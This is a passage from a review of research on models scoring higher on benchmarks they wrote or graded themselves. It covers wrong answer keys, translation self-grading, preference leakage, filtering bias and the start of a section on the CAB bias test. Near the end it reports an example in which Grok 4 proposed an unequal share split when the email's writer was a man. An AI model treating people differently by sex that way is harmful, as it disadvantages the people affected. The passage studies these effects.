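That support is weaker than it sounds, because ConStat relies on much the same comparison that raised the suspicion. Wrong answer keys could also produce the pattern. About 12% of the generated mathematics keys were wrong, and a strong model loses points when it answers such a question correctly. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they scored accurate models against a less accurate model's answers. QwQ-32B, which wrote the most accurate keys, may have lost points on the other models' tests for this reason.

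Whatever the explanation, it affects the individual values much more than the averages. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative performances on any one test average exactly 1. If a leak raises one model's figure on MATH, the others' figures must fall by the same total. The 0.103 therefore means that the models scored, on average, 10.3% above the group's average on their own tests, and leaked MATH questions can't have produced that. Leaks could have changed how the total is divided among the models, and on MMLU-Pro they may well have done so. The three models that ConStat did not flag there had self-biases between 0.11 and 0.13, while the highest among the other four was 0.027.

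### Separating three causes

A model that writes a whole test chooses the subject matter, the wording and the keys. To measure these separately, the researchers mixed human-made and model-made parts, then compared each mixture with the original human-made test:

- **Wrong keys.** The questions came from people, and the target model supplied the keys.
- **Subject matter.** The target model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded them and supplied new keys.
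- **Wording.** The target model reworded human-written questions, and the human-made keys stayed.

These are the averages for the seven models:

| | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The wrong answer keys had by far the largest effect in both fields. Yuan and colleagues calculate that the keys account for 67% of the sum of the estimated effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is supposed to explain the self-bias, but it exceeds the directly measured self-bias by a third in mathematics and by nearly a fifth in language understanding.

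The three effects need not add up, because each comes from a separate comparison with the human-made test. They can overlap in a test that a model writes alone. A model that picks topics it knows well will probably make fewer mistakes in its answer keys, and so gain less from repeating those mistakes. The measurement of wrong keys used questions that people chose, so it would not reflect this overlap.

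o3-mini also stood in for people, since hiring annotators for so many combinations was impractical. It makes mistakes of its own, and it comes from the same company as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If the three share errors, the two GPT-4o models would get credit for some wrong answers in the subject-matter test, and the figure for subject matter would be too high. That figure may also include the effect of distractors, because the target model wrote the options for its own questions. As the second section explained, a model's own distractors can lower its score, so a disadvantage from the distractors could be hiding part of an advantage from the topics.

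The smallest effects are tiny in practice. If the reference models average 60% on a 650-question test, a wording effect of 0.006 amounts to two or three questions.

The importance of wrong keys also undermines an argument from the BenchMaker paper. There, Yuan and colleagues showed that a share *k* of randomly wrong keys would not affect the statistical test of whether model A is better than model B. The proof assumes that both models match a wrong key equally often. If they match it with different probabilities, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, the expected difference between their scores is

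(1 − *k*) × (difference in accuracy on the sound items) + *k* × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

The second term disappears only if the probabilities are equal. They are not equal when A wrote the keys, and in the second section's worked example the gap between them was large enough to reverse the ranking.

### A newer test with planned answers

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write better keys. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for judges in which the key comes from a plan. The generator writes two conversations about the same document and puts one flaw, such as a needless refusal, into one turn of one conversation. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Another model checks that the flaw appears in the planned place and that the document supports everything else.

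The researchers built the test once with GPT-5.5 as the generator and once with Claude Opus 4.7, and ranked 21 judges on each version. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own version and seventh on the other. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own version and 11th on the other. The remaining 19 judges ranked in almost the same order on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

So a model can still have an advantage on its own test after another model has checked the keys. One possible reason is that the types of flaw are open to interpretation. The key depends on how the generator applies a label such as "disorganized", and the same model probably applies it the same way as a judge. The size of each jump is uncertain because the evidence covers only two generators, and the ranking for Opus 4.7's version rests on 107 pairs of conversations.

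### The remedy, step by step

*Silencer* is also the name of the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose. It uses several generators and works as follows:

1. **Pool the topics.** Each generator lists attributes for the test, with possible values for each. Every generator then sees all the lists, drops poor attributes, merges duplicates and fills gaps. It writes its questions from the combined list, so they depend less on the topics it would have chosen alone.
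2. **Swap the wording.** For each question, the program picks one of the generators at random to rephrase it without changing its meaning.
3. **Correct the keys.** All the generators answer the rephrased question and explain their reasoning. The model that wrote the question reads the answers and decides on the final key.
4. **Weight the tests.** The program combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with the combined result.

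The last step estimates which tests are biased without using a human-made test. It first weights all the tests equally and calculates each model's average score across them. It then sets each test's weight in proportion to the correlation between its scores and those averages. A test with a negative correlation gets almost no weight. The new weights change the averages, so the calculation repeats until the weights settle.

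If three tests end up with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their weights are 45%, 40% and 15%, and a final test of 1,000 questions would take 450, 400 and 150 from them. The researchers also tried weighting tests by the generator's accuracy or by a direct estimate of its self-bias, but the weights based on agreement tracked actual self-bias much better.

### How well it worked

For the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues added nine reference models that wrote no tests, and a third task, commonsense reasoning, with HellaSwag as the human-made reference. They averaged the results over 1,000 random selections of generators and reference models. Besides self-bias, they measured the correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated test and on the human-made one. These are the results with BenchMaker, with self-bias first and the correlation second:

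| Version | Mathematics | Language | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 / 0.786 | 0.080 / 0.682 | 0.110 / 0.648 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 / 0.789 | 0.075 / 0.691 | 0.106 / 0.656 |
| Swapped wording only | 0.107 / 0.795 | 0.076 / 0.684 | 0.111 / 0.651 |
| Corrected keys only | 0.111 / 0.830 | 0.058 / 0.706 | 0.102 / 0.658 |
| All three | 0.100 / 0.837 | 0.052 / 0.715 | 0.093 / 0.663 |
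| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 / 0.922 | 0.008 / 0.795 | 0.018 / 0.783 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 / 0.939 | 0.001 / 0.834 | 0.005 / 0.815 |

The remedy also worked with AttrPrompt, a simpler way of generating tests. Yuan and colleagues report that, across both methods and all three tasks, the average correlation with the human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833 and the average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The full procedure uses roughly 30% more tokens than generating tests without the remedy.

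Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100, and combining the tests equally then lowered it to 0.022. Correcting the keys improved the correlation the most in all three tasks. But although wrong keys were the largest cause, correcting them reduced self-bias in mathematics slightly less than swapping the wording did.

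The likely reason is that most of the wrong keys survived. As judged by o3-mini, the share of correct mathematics keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, a net reduction of about one wrong key in eight. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys, the share fell from 90.0% to 89.1%. The model that wrote the question still chooses the final key, and it may choose its own wrong answer again when that answer appears among the others.

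Combining tests works largely by dilution. If a model has an advantage only on its own questions, and those make up a third of the test, its advantage on the whole test is about a third as large. A third of 0.100 is 0.033, close to the measured self-bias of 0.031 with three generators and equal shares. With seven generators, dilution alone would give 0.014, but the measured figure was 0.008. The weights lowered self-bias only to 0.030 with three generators, because the program had little basis for identifying the biased tests among so few. With seven, they lowered it to 0.005.

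Writing more questions does not reduce self-bias the way adding generators does. Yuan and colleagues doubled the number of questions per subject and then doubled it again, and self-bias with equal shares stayed at about 0.021. Longer tests reduce random error, but not a model's systematic advantage on its own questions.

An average self-bias near zero doesn't guarantee that every model gets a fair score. In the first experiment, a disadvantage counted as a negative number in the averages. If the later averages were calculated the same way, one model's advantage could cancel another's disadvantage. The correlations with the human-made tests are a useful second check, and they still showed considerable disagreement for language understanding and commonsense reasoning.

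Those tests are also imperfect references. Yuan and colleagues suspect that four of the seven generators had seen MMLU-Pro questions, and audits have found many faulty items in both MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag. Results from a fairer test could therefore match theirs less closely.

A high correlation can also hide self-bias completely. The BenchMaker paper reports a correlation of 0.969 between tests that GPT-4o mini wrote and MMLU-Pro, across 21 models. GPT-4o mini was not among the 21, so the comparison could not have detected an advantage for it. The models also ranged from small, older ones to much stronger ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

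### Mistakes that all the generators share

The remedy depends on the generators making different mistakes. Suppose one generator writes the planet question from the first section with Venus as the key, and the others also answer Venus. The correction step then confirms the wrong key. Combining the tests does not reduce the error if every generator makes it in its own questions. The weighting can even increase the error, because a generator that answers correctly will write a test that agrees less with the others and so gets less weight.

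Such errors are hard to see in the self-bias figures. If a wrong key raises all the generators' scores equally, the gain shows up only when they are compared with other models. The nine extra reference models allow that comparison, but it won't reveal a mistake that the reference models also make.

Several of the seven generators were also related to one another. Two came from OpenAI. Alibaba developed Qwen-Plus and QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share errors even when their developers and designs differ, so choosing generators from seven unrelated companies would help only up to a point.

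*Silencer* has the model that wrote a question weigh the other models' reasoning instead of counting their votes, so one good argument could in principle outweigh six bad ones. But if none of the models can produce the right answer, none will offer a good argument for it, and the correction has to come from outside the group, such as from an expert, a statute or a calculation that a computer can check.

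## Three models write and grade their own translation tests

Wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias when seven models wrote their own mathematics and language tests. A sentence can have many good translations, so a translation test has no answer key and needs a grader. Xu and colleagues had three models write the source texts, translate them and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first.

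### How the tests work

The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba (a language of Zambia), Aymara (from the Andes), Luo (from East Africa) and Kurdish. The researchers chose languages with less written material because the models' translations from them differ more in quality. For each language, the procedure was as follows:

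1. One model writes 200 source texts. The prompt sets a random topic, style and length for each, to make the texts varied. The model also writes a reference translation, but the grading doesn't use it.
2. All three models translate every text into English.
3. The model that wrote the texts grades each translation from 1 to 6.
4. The researchers convert the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and average the ranks over the 200 texts.

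Each model takes a turn as writer and grader, so there are three tests per language. Self-bias here is the rank-based measure from the first section, a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so negative numbers mean self-preference. These are the ranks for Bemba:

| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
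| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 | −0.20 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 | −0.62 |

For Gemini, the calculation is 1.00 − (1.52 + 1.70) ÷ 2 = −0.61. The published figure is −0.59, probably because the published ranks come from a slightly different calculation. Gemini's rank of 1.00 means it almost never graded a rival's translation above its own. Claude came first on its own test and last on both of the others.

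The results for the four languages were:

| From | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Aymara | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| Luo | −0.30 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Kurdish | 0.005 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write more varied texts in Kurdish than in Bemba, Aymara or Luo because they were trained on more of it. That can't fully explain Gemini's result, because Claude's self-bias on Kurdish was still large.

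### Tied grades distort the comparison

If a grader never gave equal grades, the three ranks for each text would add up to 6. For Bemba, they add up to an average of 3.85 on Gemini's test, 4.63 on GPT-4.1's and 4.41 on Claude's. Translations with equal grades evidently share the better rank, and Gemini gave equal grades most often. These ties moved every model's rank on Gemini's test closer to 1, including Gemini's own, which makes Gemini look more biased than it was.

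A rough correction is to subtract each test's average rank from all the ranks on that test. The self-bias for Bemba then becomes −0.39 for Gemini, −0.36 for GPT-4.1 and −0.67 for Claude. Across the four languages, the averages become −0.26, −0.40 and −0.44. All three models still favor themselves, but Claude no longer appears almost twice as biased as GPT-4.1. The correction is rough because ties also shrink the gaps between ranks.

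### Writing the test and grading it

A model could raise its score by writing texts that suit it or by grading its own translations generously. Xu and colleagues measured these two effects separately. In one experiment, the models wrote the texts and MetricX, a translation-scoring program, graded the translations. In another, the models graded translations of texts that people had written for FLORES-200, a standard translation test.

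| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes, MetricX grades | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| People write, model grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All nine figures are negative, so a model can have an advantage on texts it wrote even if it doesn't grade the results. Using an outside grader therefore removes only part of the problem.

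Only Claude's figures support Xu and colleagues' further conclusion that the two effects add up and that doing both jobs always produces more bias than doing either one. Claude's self-bias figure for both jobs is larger than the sum of its figures for each job alone, which is −0.396. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both jobs.

The three rows are also hard to compare. The grading experiment used different texts, as the researchers acknowledge. MetricX gives decimal scores, which should rarely tie, while grades from 1 to 6 often do. A difference of 0.1 in average rank therefore does not mean the same thing in each row.

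### How independent is MetricX?

*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the program as a language model trained further on people's ratings of translations in nearly 50 language pairs. The program predicts a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Xu and colleagues used a version that needs only the source text and the translation, and described it as entirely outside the tested model families. But Google developed both MetricX and Gemini, and two of the people who built MetricX-24 also worked on the self-bias study.

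The shared origin of MetricX and Gemini would cause a problem only if MetricX gave especially inflated scores to Gemini's translations of Gemini's own texts. If it scored all of Gemini's translations a little too high, Gemini's rank would improve on all three tests, and the subtraction would cancel most of the effect. GPT-4.1 also had a larger self-bias than Gemini when MetricX did the grading.

The program's accuracy is a more serious concern. Juraska and colleagues tested it mainly on translation between English and German or Chinese, so it may be much less reliable for Bemba or Aymara. Its connection to Google's models has also become closer, because the next version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), uses Google's open model Gemma 3.

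### Why writing the texts might help

Xu and colleagues propose that a model asked for both a text and its reference translation avoids texts that it can't translate well. To check, they also had the models write texts without references. Asking for a reference as well improved the MetricX score for Gemini's Bemba texts from 8.49 to 2.73, but the scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude improved by less than one point. The pattern was the same for Aymara.

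Texts that are easier to translate could help all three translators equally, though, and these scores don't show whether the model that wrote the texts gained more than the other two. The self-bias on Bemba didn't disappear without the references either. It shrank slightly for Gemini (−0.59 to −0.52) but grew for GPT-4.1 (−0.20 to −0.25) and Claude (−0.62 to −0.76).

The researchers' main explanation is that each model has a "dialect", or habitual wording. They measured this with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short character sequences two texts share. They compared each text with all the others by the same model, averaged the five highest scores, and then averaged the results over all the texts. They did the same with the texts of each rival.

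Each model's Bemba texts were more similar to one another than to those of either other model, even though the topics differed. The gap in similarity, measured against the closer of the other two models, was 2.2 to 5.5 points. For texts written in English, the gap was about 0.3 points or less for Gemini and Claude, and 1.9 to 2.5 points for GPT-4.1. The models also used a smaller variety of words in Bemba and Aymara than the human writers of FLORES-200.

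A model might translate its own habitual phrases more accurately than another model would. It might also recognize and prefer its own style when grading. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports that GPT-4 was better than two weaker models at recognizing summaries it had written, and that all three models favored their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

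Some of the texts were also defective. In one Aymara text about cell phones, Gemini repeated the word *lurawinak* dozens of times. In its own English translation, Gemini left out the repetition and wrote that people use phones for "various other activities". Xu and colleagues counted a text as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. By this measure, 22.3% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts were degenerate, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

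They suggest that a model gains an advantage by cleaning up its own degenerate texts better than its rivals do. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its own 89 degenerate texts, while GPT-4.1 removed it from 8 of them and Claude from 5. That gives Gemini an advantage on only about four to seven of its 400 texts, far too few to explain its self-bias. GPT-4.1 did no better than the others on its own 23 degenerate texts. Claude had the strongest self-bias but no degenerate texts, so its advantage must have another cause.

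### Translating out of English

The models showed much less self-bias when they wrote the source texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara. The six figures ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, and four were positive. Xu and colleagues argue that the models are all fluent in English, write varied texts in it, and so leave fewer traces of their own style.

This could explain why writing the texts gives less of an advantage in English, but it can't explain what happened in the grading experiment, where people had written all the source texts. The models' self-bias as graders was still much stronger for translations into English:

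| Model only grades | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Out of English | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Repeated misreadings might explain some of this. If a model misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it, it will probably misread it again when grading and approve its own mistake. The misreading then has the same effect as a wrong answer key. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with judges in general. A judge may appear to favor its own answers to questions it got wrong because it finds those questions hard to judge, whoever wrote the answers. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

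However, a model with poor Bemba should also overlook its own mistakes when translating into Bemba, yet the self-bias mostly disappeared in that direction. Perhaps the models judged Bemba so badly that they missed their rivals' mistakes too, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing more varied texts

If repetitive texts cause self-bias, choosing varied ones should reduce it. Xu and colleagues took the 200 texts that each model had written in each language and selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. These are the average results for Bemba and Aymara:

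| Who grades | Texts selected | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| MetricX | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX | Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| The model itself | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The model itself | Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

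With MetricX as the grader, all three models had significantly less self-bias on the varied texts than on the repetitive ones. The paper calls Claude's improvement more modest, but in its figures that improvement is the largest, from −0.205 to 0.045.

When the models graded the translations themselves, the improvement was significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1, which had slightly less self-bias on the random texts than on the varied ones. Claude's self-bias was still −0.600 on the varied texts, although it disappeared when MetricX did the grading. Varied texts reduce the advantage a model gets from writing the test, but not its bias toward its own translations when it grades them.

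Xu and colleagues regard this as evidence that a lack of variety causes self-bias, because the bias changed when they changed the variety. But they changed the variety by selecting texts, and the varied texts may also have differed in length, difficulty or number of defects. The method also requires a builder to generate four times as many texts as the test needs. It may still be worth using if an outside grader scores the translations.

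### Open-ended questions

To see whether the results apply beyond translation, Xu and colleagues had the same three models write prompts for a chatbot, answer them and grade the answers. They modeled the task on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but no people voted in this experiment. One of the English prompts was "In Albion's ledger, where fortunes entwine, what unseen current shapes the City's final line?"

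The corrected figures below use the same adjustment for ties as before.

| Language of the prompts | | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Published | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| | Corrected for ties | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Korean | Published | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| | Corrected for ties | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Bemba | Published | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |
| | Corrected for ties | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.31 |

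Xu and colleagues describe the self-bias in English and Korean as close to zero, but GPT-4.1's published figure is about −0.2 in all three languages. Much of that figure seems to come from ties. The other two models also ranked better on GPT-4.1's tests than on the other tests, which suggests that GPT-4.1 often gave several answers the same grade. After the correction, all three models have a small self-bias in English and Korean, and Gemini and Claude have a much larger one in Bemba. The corrected figures support the researchers' conclusion better than the published ones do.

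### Limits of the evidence

The study uses the opinions of only two other models as the standard for each model's true quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that a judge may prefer its own answers because they really are better, so they compare the judge's scores with more reliable "gold" judgments. Subtracting the peers' rankings partly solves the same problem, but in this study the peers are biased too.

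That makes the measured self-bias too large. Suppose three models translate equally well, so each should have an average rank of 2, but each ranks itself 0.2 places too high. It must then rank each of the other two 0.1 places too low. Every model gets 1.8 on its own test and 2.1 on the other two, so its measured self-bias is −0.3, although it moved itself up by only 0.2. With ten models, it would be −0.22. Comparing more models would therefore bring the measure closer to the real effect, and having people grade some of the translations would check the self-bias directly.

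The low self-bias in widely used languages is also hard to interpret, because grades close to the maximum leave little room for a preference to show. On a test of translation from Chinese to English, all three models gave themselves the highest grade, but by tiny margins. Gemini, for example, gave its own translations an average grade of 6.000 and each rival's 5.998. Harder Chinese texts might reveal more self-bias.

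Self-bias is also less of a problem when the models differ greatly in quality. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each used Bemba tests to rank three open models, and all put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. Gemini did not favor Gemma, which Google also makes. It gave Gemma an average rank of 1.125, between GPT-4.1's 1.110 and Claude's 1.160. But this is only one pair of related models, and Gemma was so far ahead that a small preference would not have changed the order.

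### When the judge's relatives supplied the training data

A judge can also favor a model that learned from its answers, a problem called *preference leakage*. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeded the average win rate that two judges gave that student. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged their own and each other's students, the average excess was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when closely related models replaced the two judges, and to 2.8% with more distantly related ones. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so the effect doesn't occur with every pair. The judges were poor at recognizing their students' answers, but a simple classifier could tell the three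 students' answers apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the excess for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge from a different company than the tested model may therefore still be biased, if the tested model was trained on answers from the judge's family.

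## Checks that found a general effect, a small one or none

The models in *Silencer* and in the translation study mostly did better on tests they had written. Studies with other designs found that a model-written test was easier for nearly every model, that only the model that wrote the test gained, or that no model family clearly gained or lost. Several of these studies used so few models or questions that they could have missed a moderate effect.

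### Model-written questions that were easier for most models

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests. DROP asks questions about Wikipedia passages that require counting or arithmetic. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies. Each CondaQA bundle pairs one question with four versions of a passage: the original, one that rewords the negation, one that changes what the negation applies to, and one that removes it. A model solves a bundle only if it answers correctly for all four.

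GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions for human writers, producing only three valid CondaQA questions out of 16. The researchers then split the task into steps, had the model write eight questions per passage, and used further model calls to discard those that broke the rules. One of the researchers judged samples of 100 or more:

| Written by GPT-4 Turbo | Valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
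| CondaQA passages, negation reworded | 96.5% |
| CondaQA passages, negation applied to something else | 88.6% |
| CondaQA passages, negation removed | 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| DROP questions with an added reasoning step | 65.0% |
| DROP passages with events in a different order | 86.0% |

Sixteen language researchers also compared human and machine versions, and they preferred the machine's more often for every type except DROP questions with an added reasoning step.

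To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid items, had three people answer each generated question, and dropped the questions on which no two people agreed. DROP scores measure word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and CondaQA scores are percentages.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated |
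|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (generator) | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

On DROP, the generated questions were easier for every model. Scores rose by an average of 20.7 points for the three OpenAI models and 21.0 for Llama and Qwen, so models from the generator's family had no special advantage.

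The gain probably overstates how much easier GPT-4 Turbo's questions were, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. DROP's builders also accepted only questions that BiDAF, the weakest filter in the AdversarialQA study, could not answer, while Gill and colleagues did not filter their questions this way.

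The human-written CondaQA sample was about as hard as the full test, and the gains there were smaller. The human-written questions were longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the machine-written ones. For a passage about manatees' teeth, GPT-4 Turbo generated the question, "If someone discovered a canine tooth, could it belong to an adult manatee?" The human writer asked whether an unknown animal's skull could be a manatee's if it had premolars. Both questions depend on the same sentence, but the machine-written one is more direct.

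### A possible family effect in 44 bundles

The bundle scores look more like a family effect. All three OpenAI models gained between 6 and 11 points, while Qwen lost 1 and Llama lost 15, dropping from first place to last.

However, there were only 44 generated bundles, so each was worth 2.3 points. The change in a single model's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and a sample this small could reliably detect only a very large family effect. The pattern also weakened when the models answered about each passage in a separate chat instead of all four in one conversation. Llama then lost 0.6 points and Qwen's score did not change, while the OpenAI models gained between 1.4 and 13.2. On the original passages alone, Qwen gained 17 points in this setting, the most of the five models.

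This study may have found so little self-bias because people supplied the answer keys, which removed the source of bias that *Silencer* found to be the largest. GPT-4 Turbo could still have benefited from familiar wording or subject matter, but it gained less than GPT-4o on both tests.

### Do only small models favor themselves?

Gill and colleagues tested several families because Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad had reported in 2024 that models can score too high on data they generated. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) specifies that the smaller models in that study were biased towards their own data and the larger ones were not. Maheshwari and colleagues called this the "bias factor".

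Later results show that large models can favor themselves too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did so in the translation study, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked much higher on its own version of *RankJudge*, the test for judges.

The type of task may explain the difference. Gill and colleagues describe the 2024 study as an analysis of generated labels. When a label is clearly right or wrong, a stronger model should make fewer mistakes in the answer key and so have fewer to repeat when it is tested. Grading a translation or naming a type of flaw leaves more to interpretation, so using a stronger model may not help. This is only a guess, because the studies used different tasks as well as different models.

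### An advantage mostly confined to the generator

*RankJudge* can better separate self-bias from ability, because Tang and colleagues changed only the generator between its two versions. A capable judge should do well on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither version, came first on both.

The 19 judges that wrote neither version included four OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, so their ranks also give some evidence about families. Their rank correlation of 0.979 limits how far any of them can have moved. The formula is

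*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of judges and *d* is how many places each one moved. With 19 judges, a correlation of 0.979 means that the squared moves add up to about 24. If one judge moves five places, at least five others must each shift by one to make room, which already gives 25 + 5 = 30. No judge among the 19 can therefore have moved more than four places. A small family effect is still possible, since all six relatives could have moved by one place without exceeding the total.

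GPT-5.5 had also checked the conversations for the published version. It apparently checked those for the second version too, since the researchers say they changed only the generator, but it still fell to seventh. Checking a test therefore seems to help a model much less than writing it.

Leaving out the two generators raised the correlation between the rankings from 0.917 to 0.979. This is a simple remedy when the aim is to rank other models, but it does not help a developer who wants to know where the generator itself ranks.

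### A filter that kept what its models got right

*JMedEthicBench*, the Japanese medical safety test, scores responses from 1 (least safe) to 10 (safest). Its filter kept a harmful request only if models from at least two of five families refused it. Refusing is the right response, so the filter kept requests that its models handled well, and any bias should raise those families' scores.

These are the average scores in the paper's appendix on filtering bias:

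| Family | Used in filtering? | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | Yes | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | Yes | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | Yes | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 2 | 5.62 |
| Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 | No | 3 | 6.17 |

The 15 models from the filtering families averaged about 7.3, or 1.1 points more than the other three. A test based on the models' ranks found no significant difference (*p* = 0.30), but a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated by resampling, ran from 0.03 to 2.11, just excluding zero. The rank test would have reached significance at the 5% level only if the filtering-family model had the higher figure in at least 40 of the 45 possible pairings.

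Testing more models would make the estimate more precise but would not show what caused the difference. Claude and GPT models may have scored higher because they are safer, because the filter favored them, or both. The families that refused most often had the most influence on which requests stayed. If those were Claude and GPT, they would also have gained the most. The paper argues that a filtering bias should have raised all five families, and notes that the other eight filtering-family models averaged only 5.96, but that low average doesn't rule out a bias that mainly helped Claude and GPT.

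The paper also notes that Claude Sonnet 4, which helped filter the requests and was also tested on them, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36. But Opus may simply be safer. Testing the same models on a sample of unfiltered requests would separate the two explanations, since a filter advantage should disappear there and a real difference in safety should remain.

A second check in the appendix accounts for ability better. Several models had turned the requests into conversations meant to persuade the tested model to comply. For each of three model families, the researchers compared 300 conversations written by models in that family with 300 written by models outside it. They subtracted each tested model's average score and each conversation's average score so that a generally safe model or an easy conversation would not distort the result.

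Gemini models scored 0.05 points lower on their own family's conversations, and Qwen models scored 0.09 points lower. Neither difference was significant. The reported statistics imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.07, so neither family is likely to have an average advantage of more than about 0.15 points. This null result is much more informative than the comparison between families.

Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on Claude's conversations, a highly significant difference. This may not be a real disadvantage, because Claude's scores were already close to the maximum. For example, Claude might score 9.5 on mild conversations and 8.5 on aggressive ones, while the average model scores 9 and 6. Claude's lead would then be 0.5 points on the mild conversations and 2.5 on the aggressive ones, so if Claude had written the mild ones, this method would report a difference of −2 points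 even if authorship had no effect. Subtracting the averages removes differences in ability and difficulty only if harder conversations lower every model's score by the same amount.

### Varying how strictly the filter selects

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) checked whether the models used to select questions had distorted their test, CAB. CAB has about 400 questions that could lead a model to treat people differently by sex, race or religion. One asks for an email proposing how three founders should split a company's shares. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the email's writer when he was a man, but an equal split when the writer was a woman.

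GPT-5-mini wrote and revised the questions. A second model answered several versions of each, which differed only in the person's group, and GPT-5-mini then rated the answers. Each rating ran from 1 to 5, and together they gave the question a *fitness* score:

fitness = bias × (1 − relevance ÷ 5) × (1 − acknowledgment ÷ 5)

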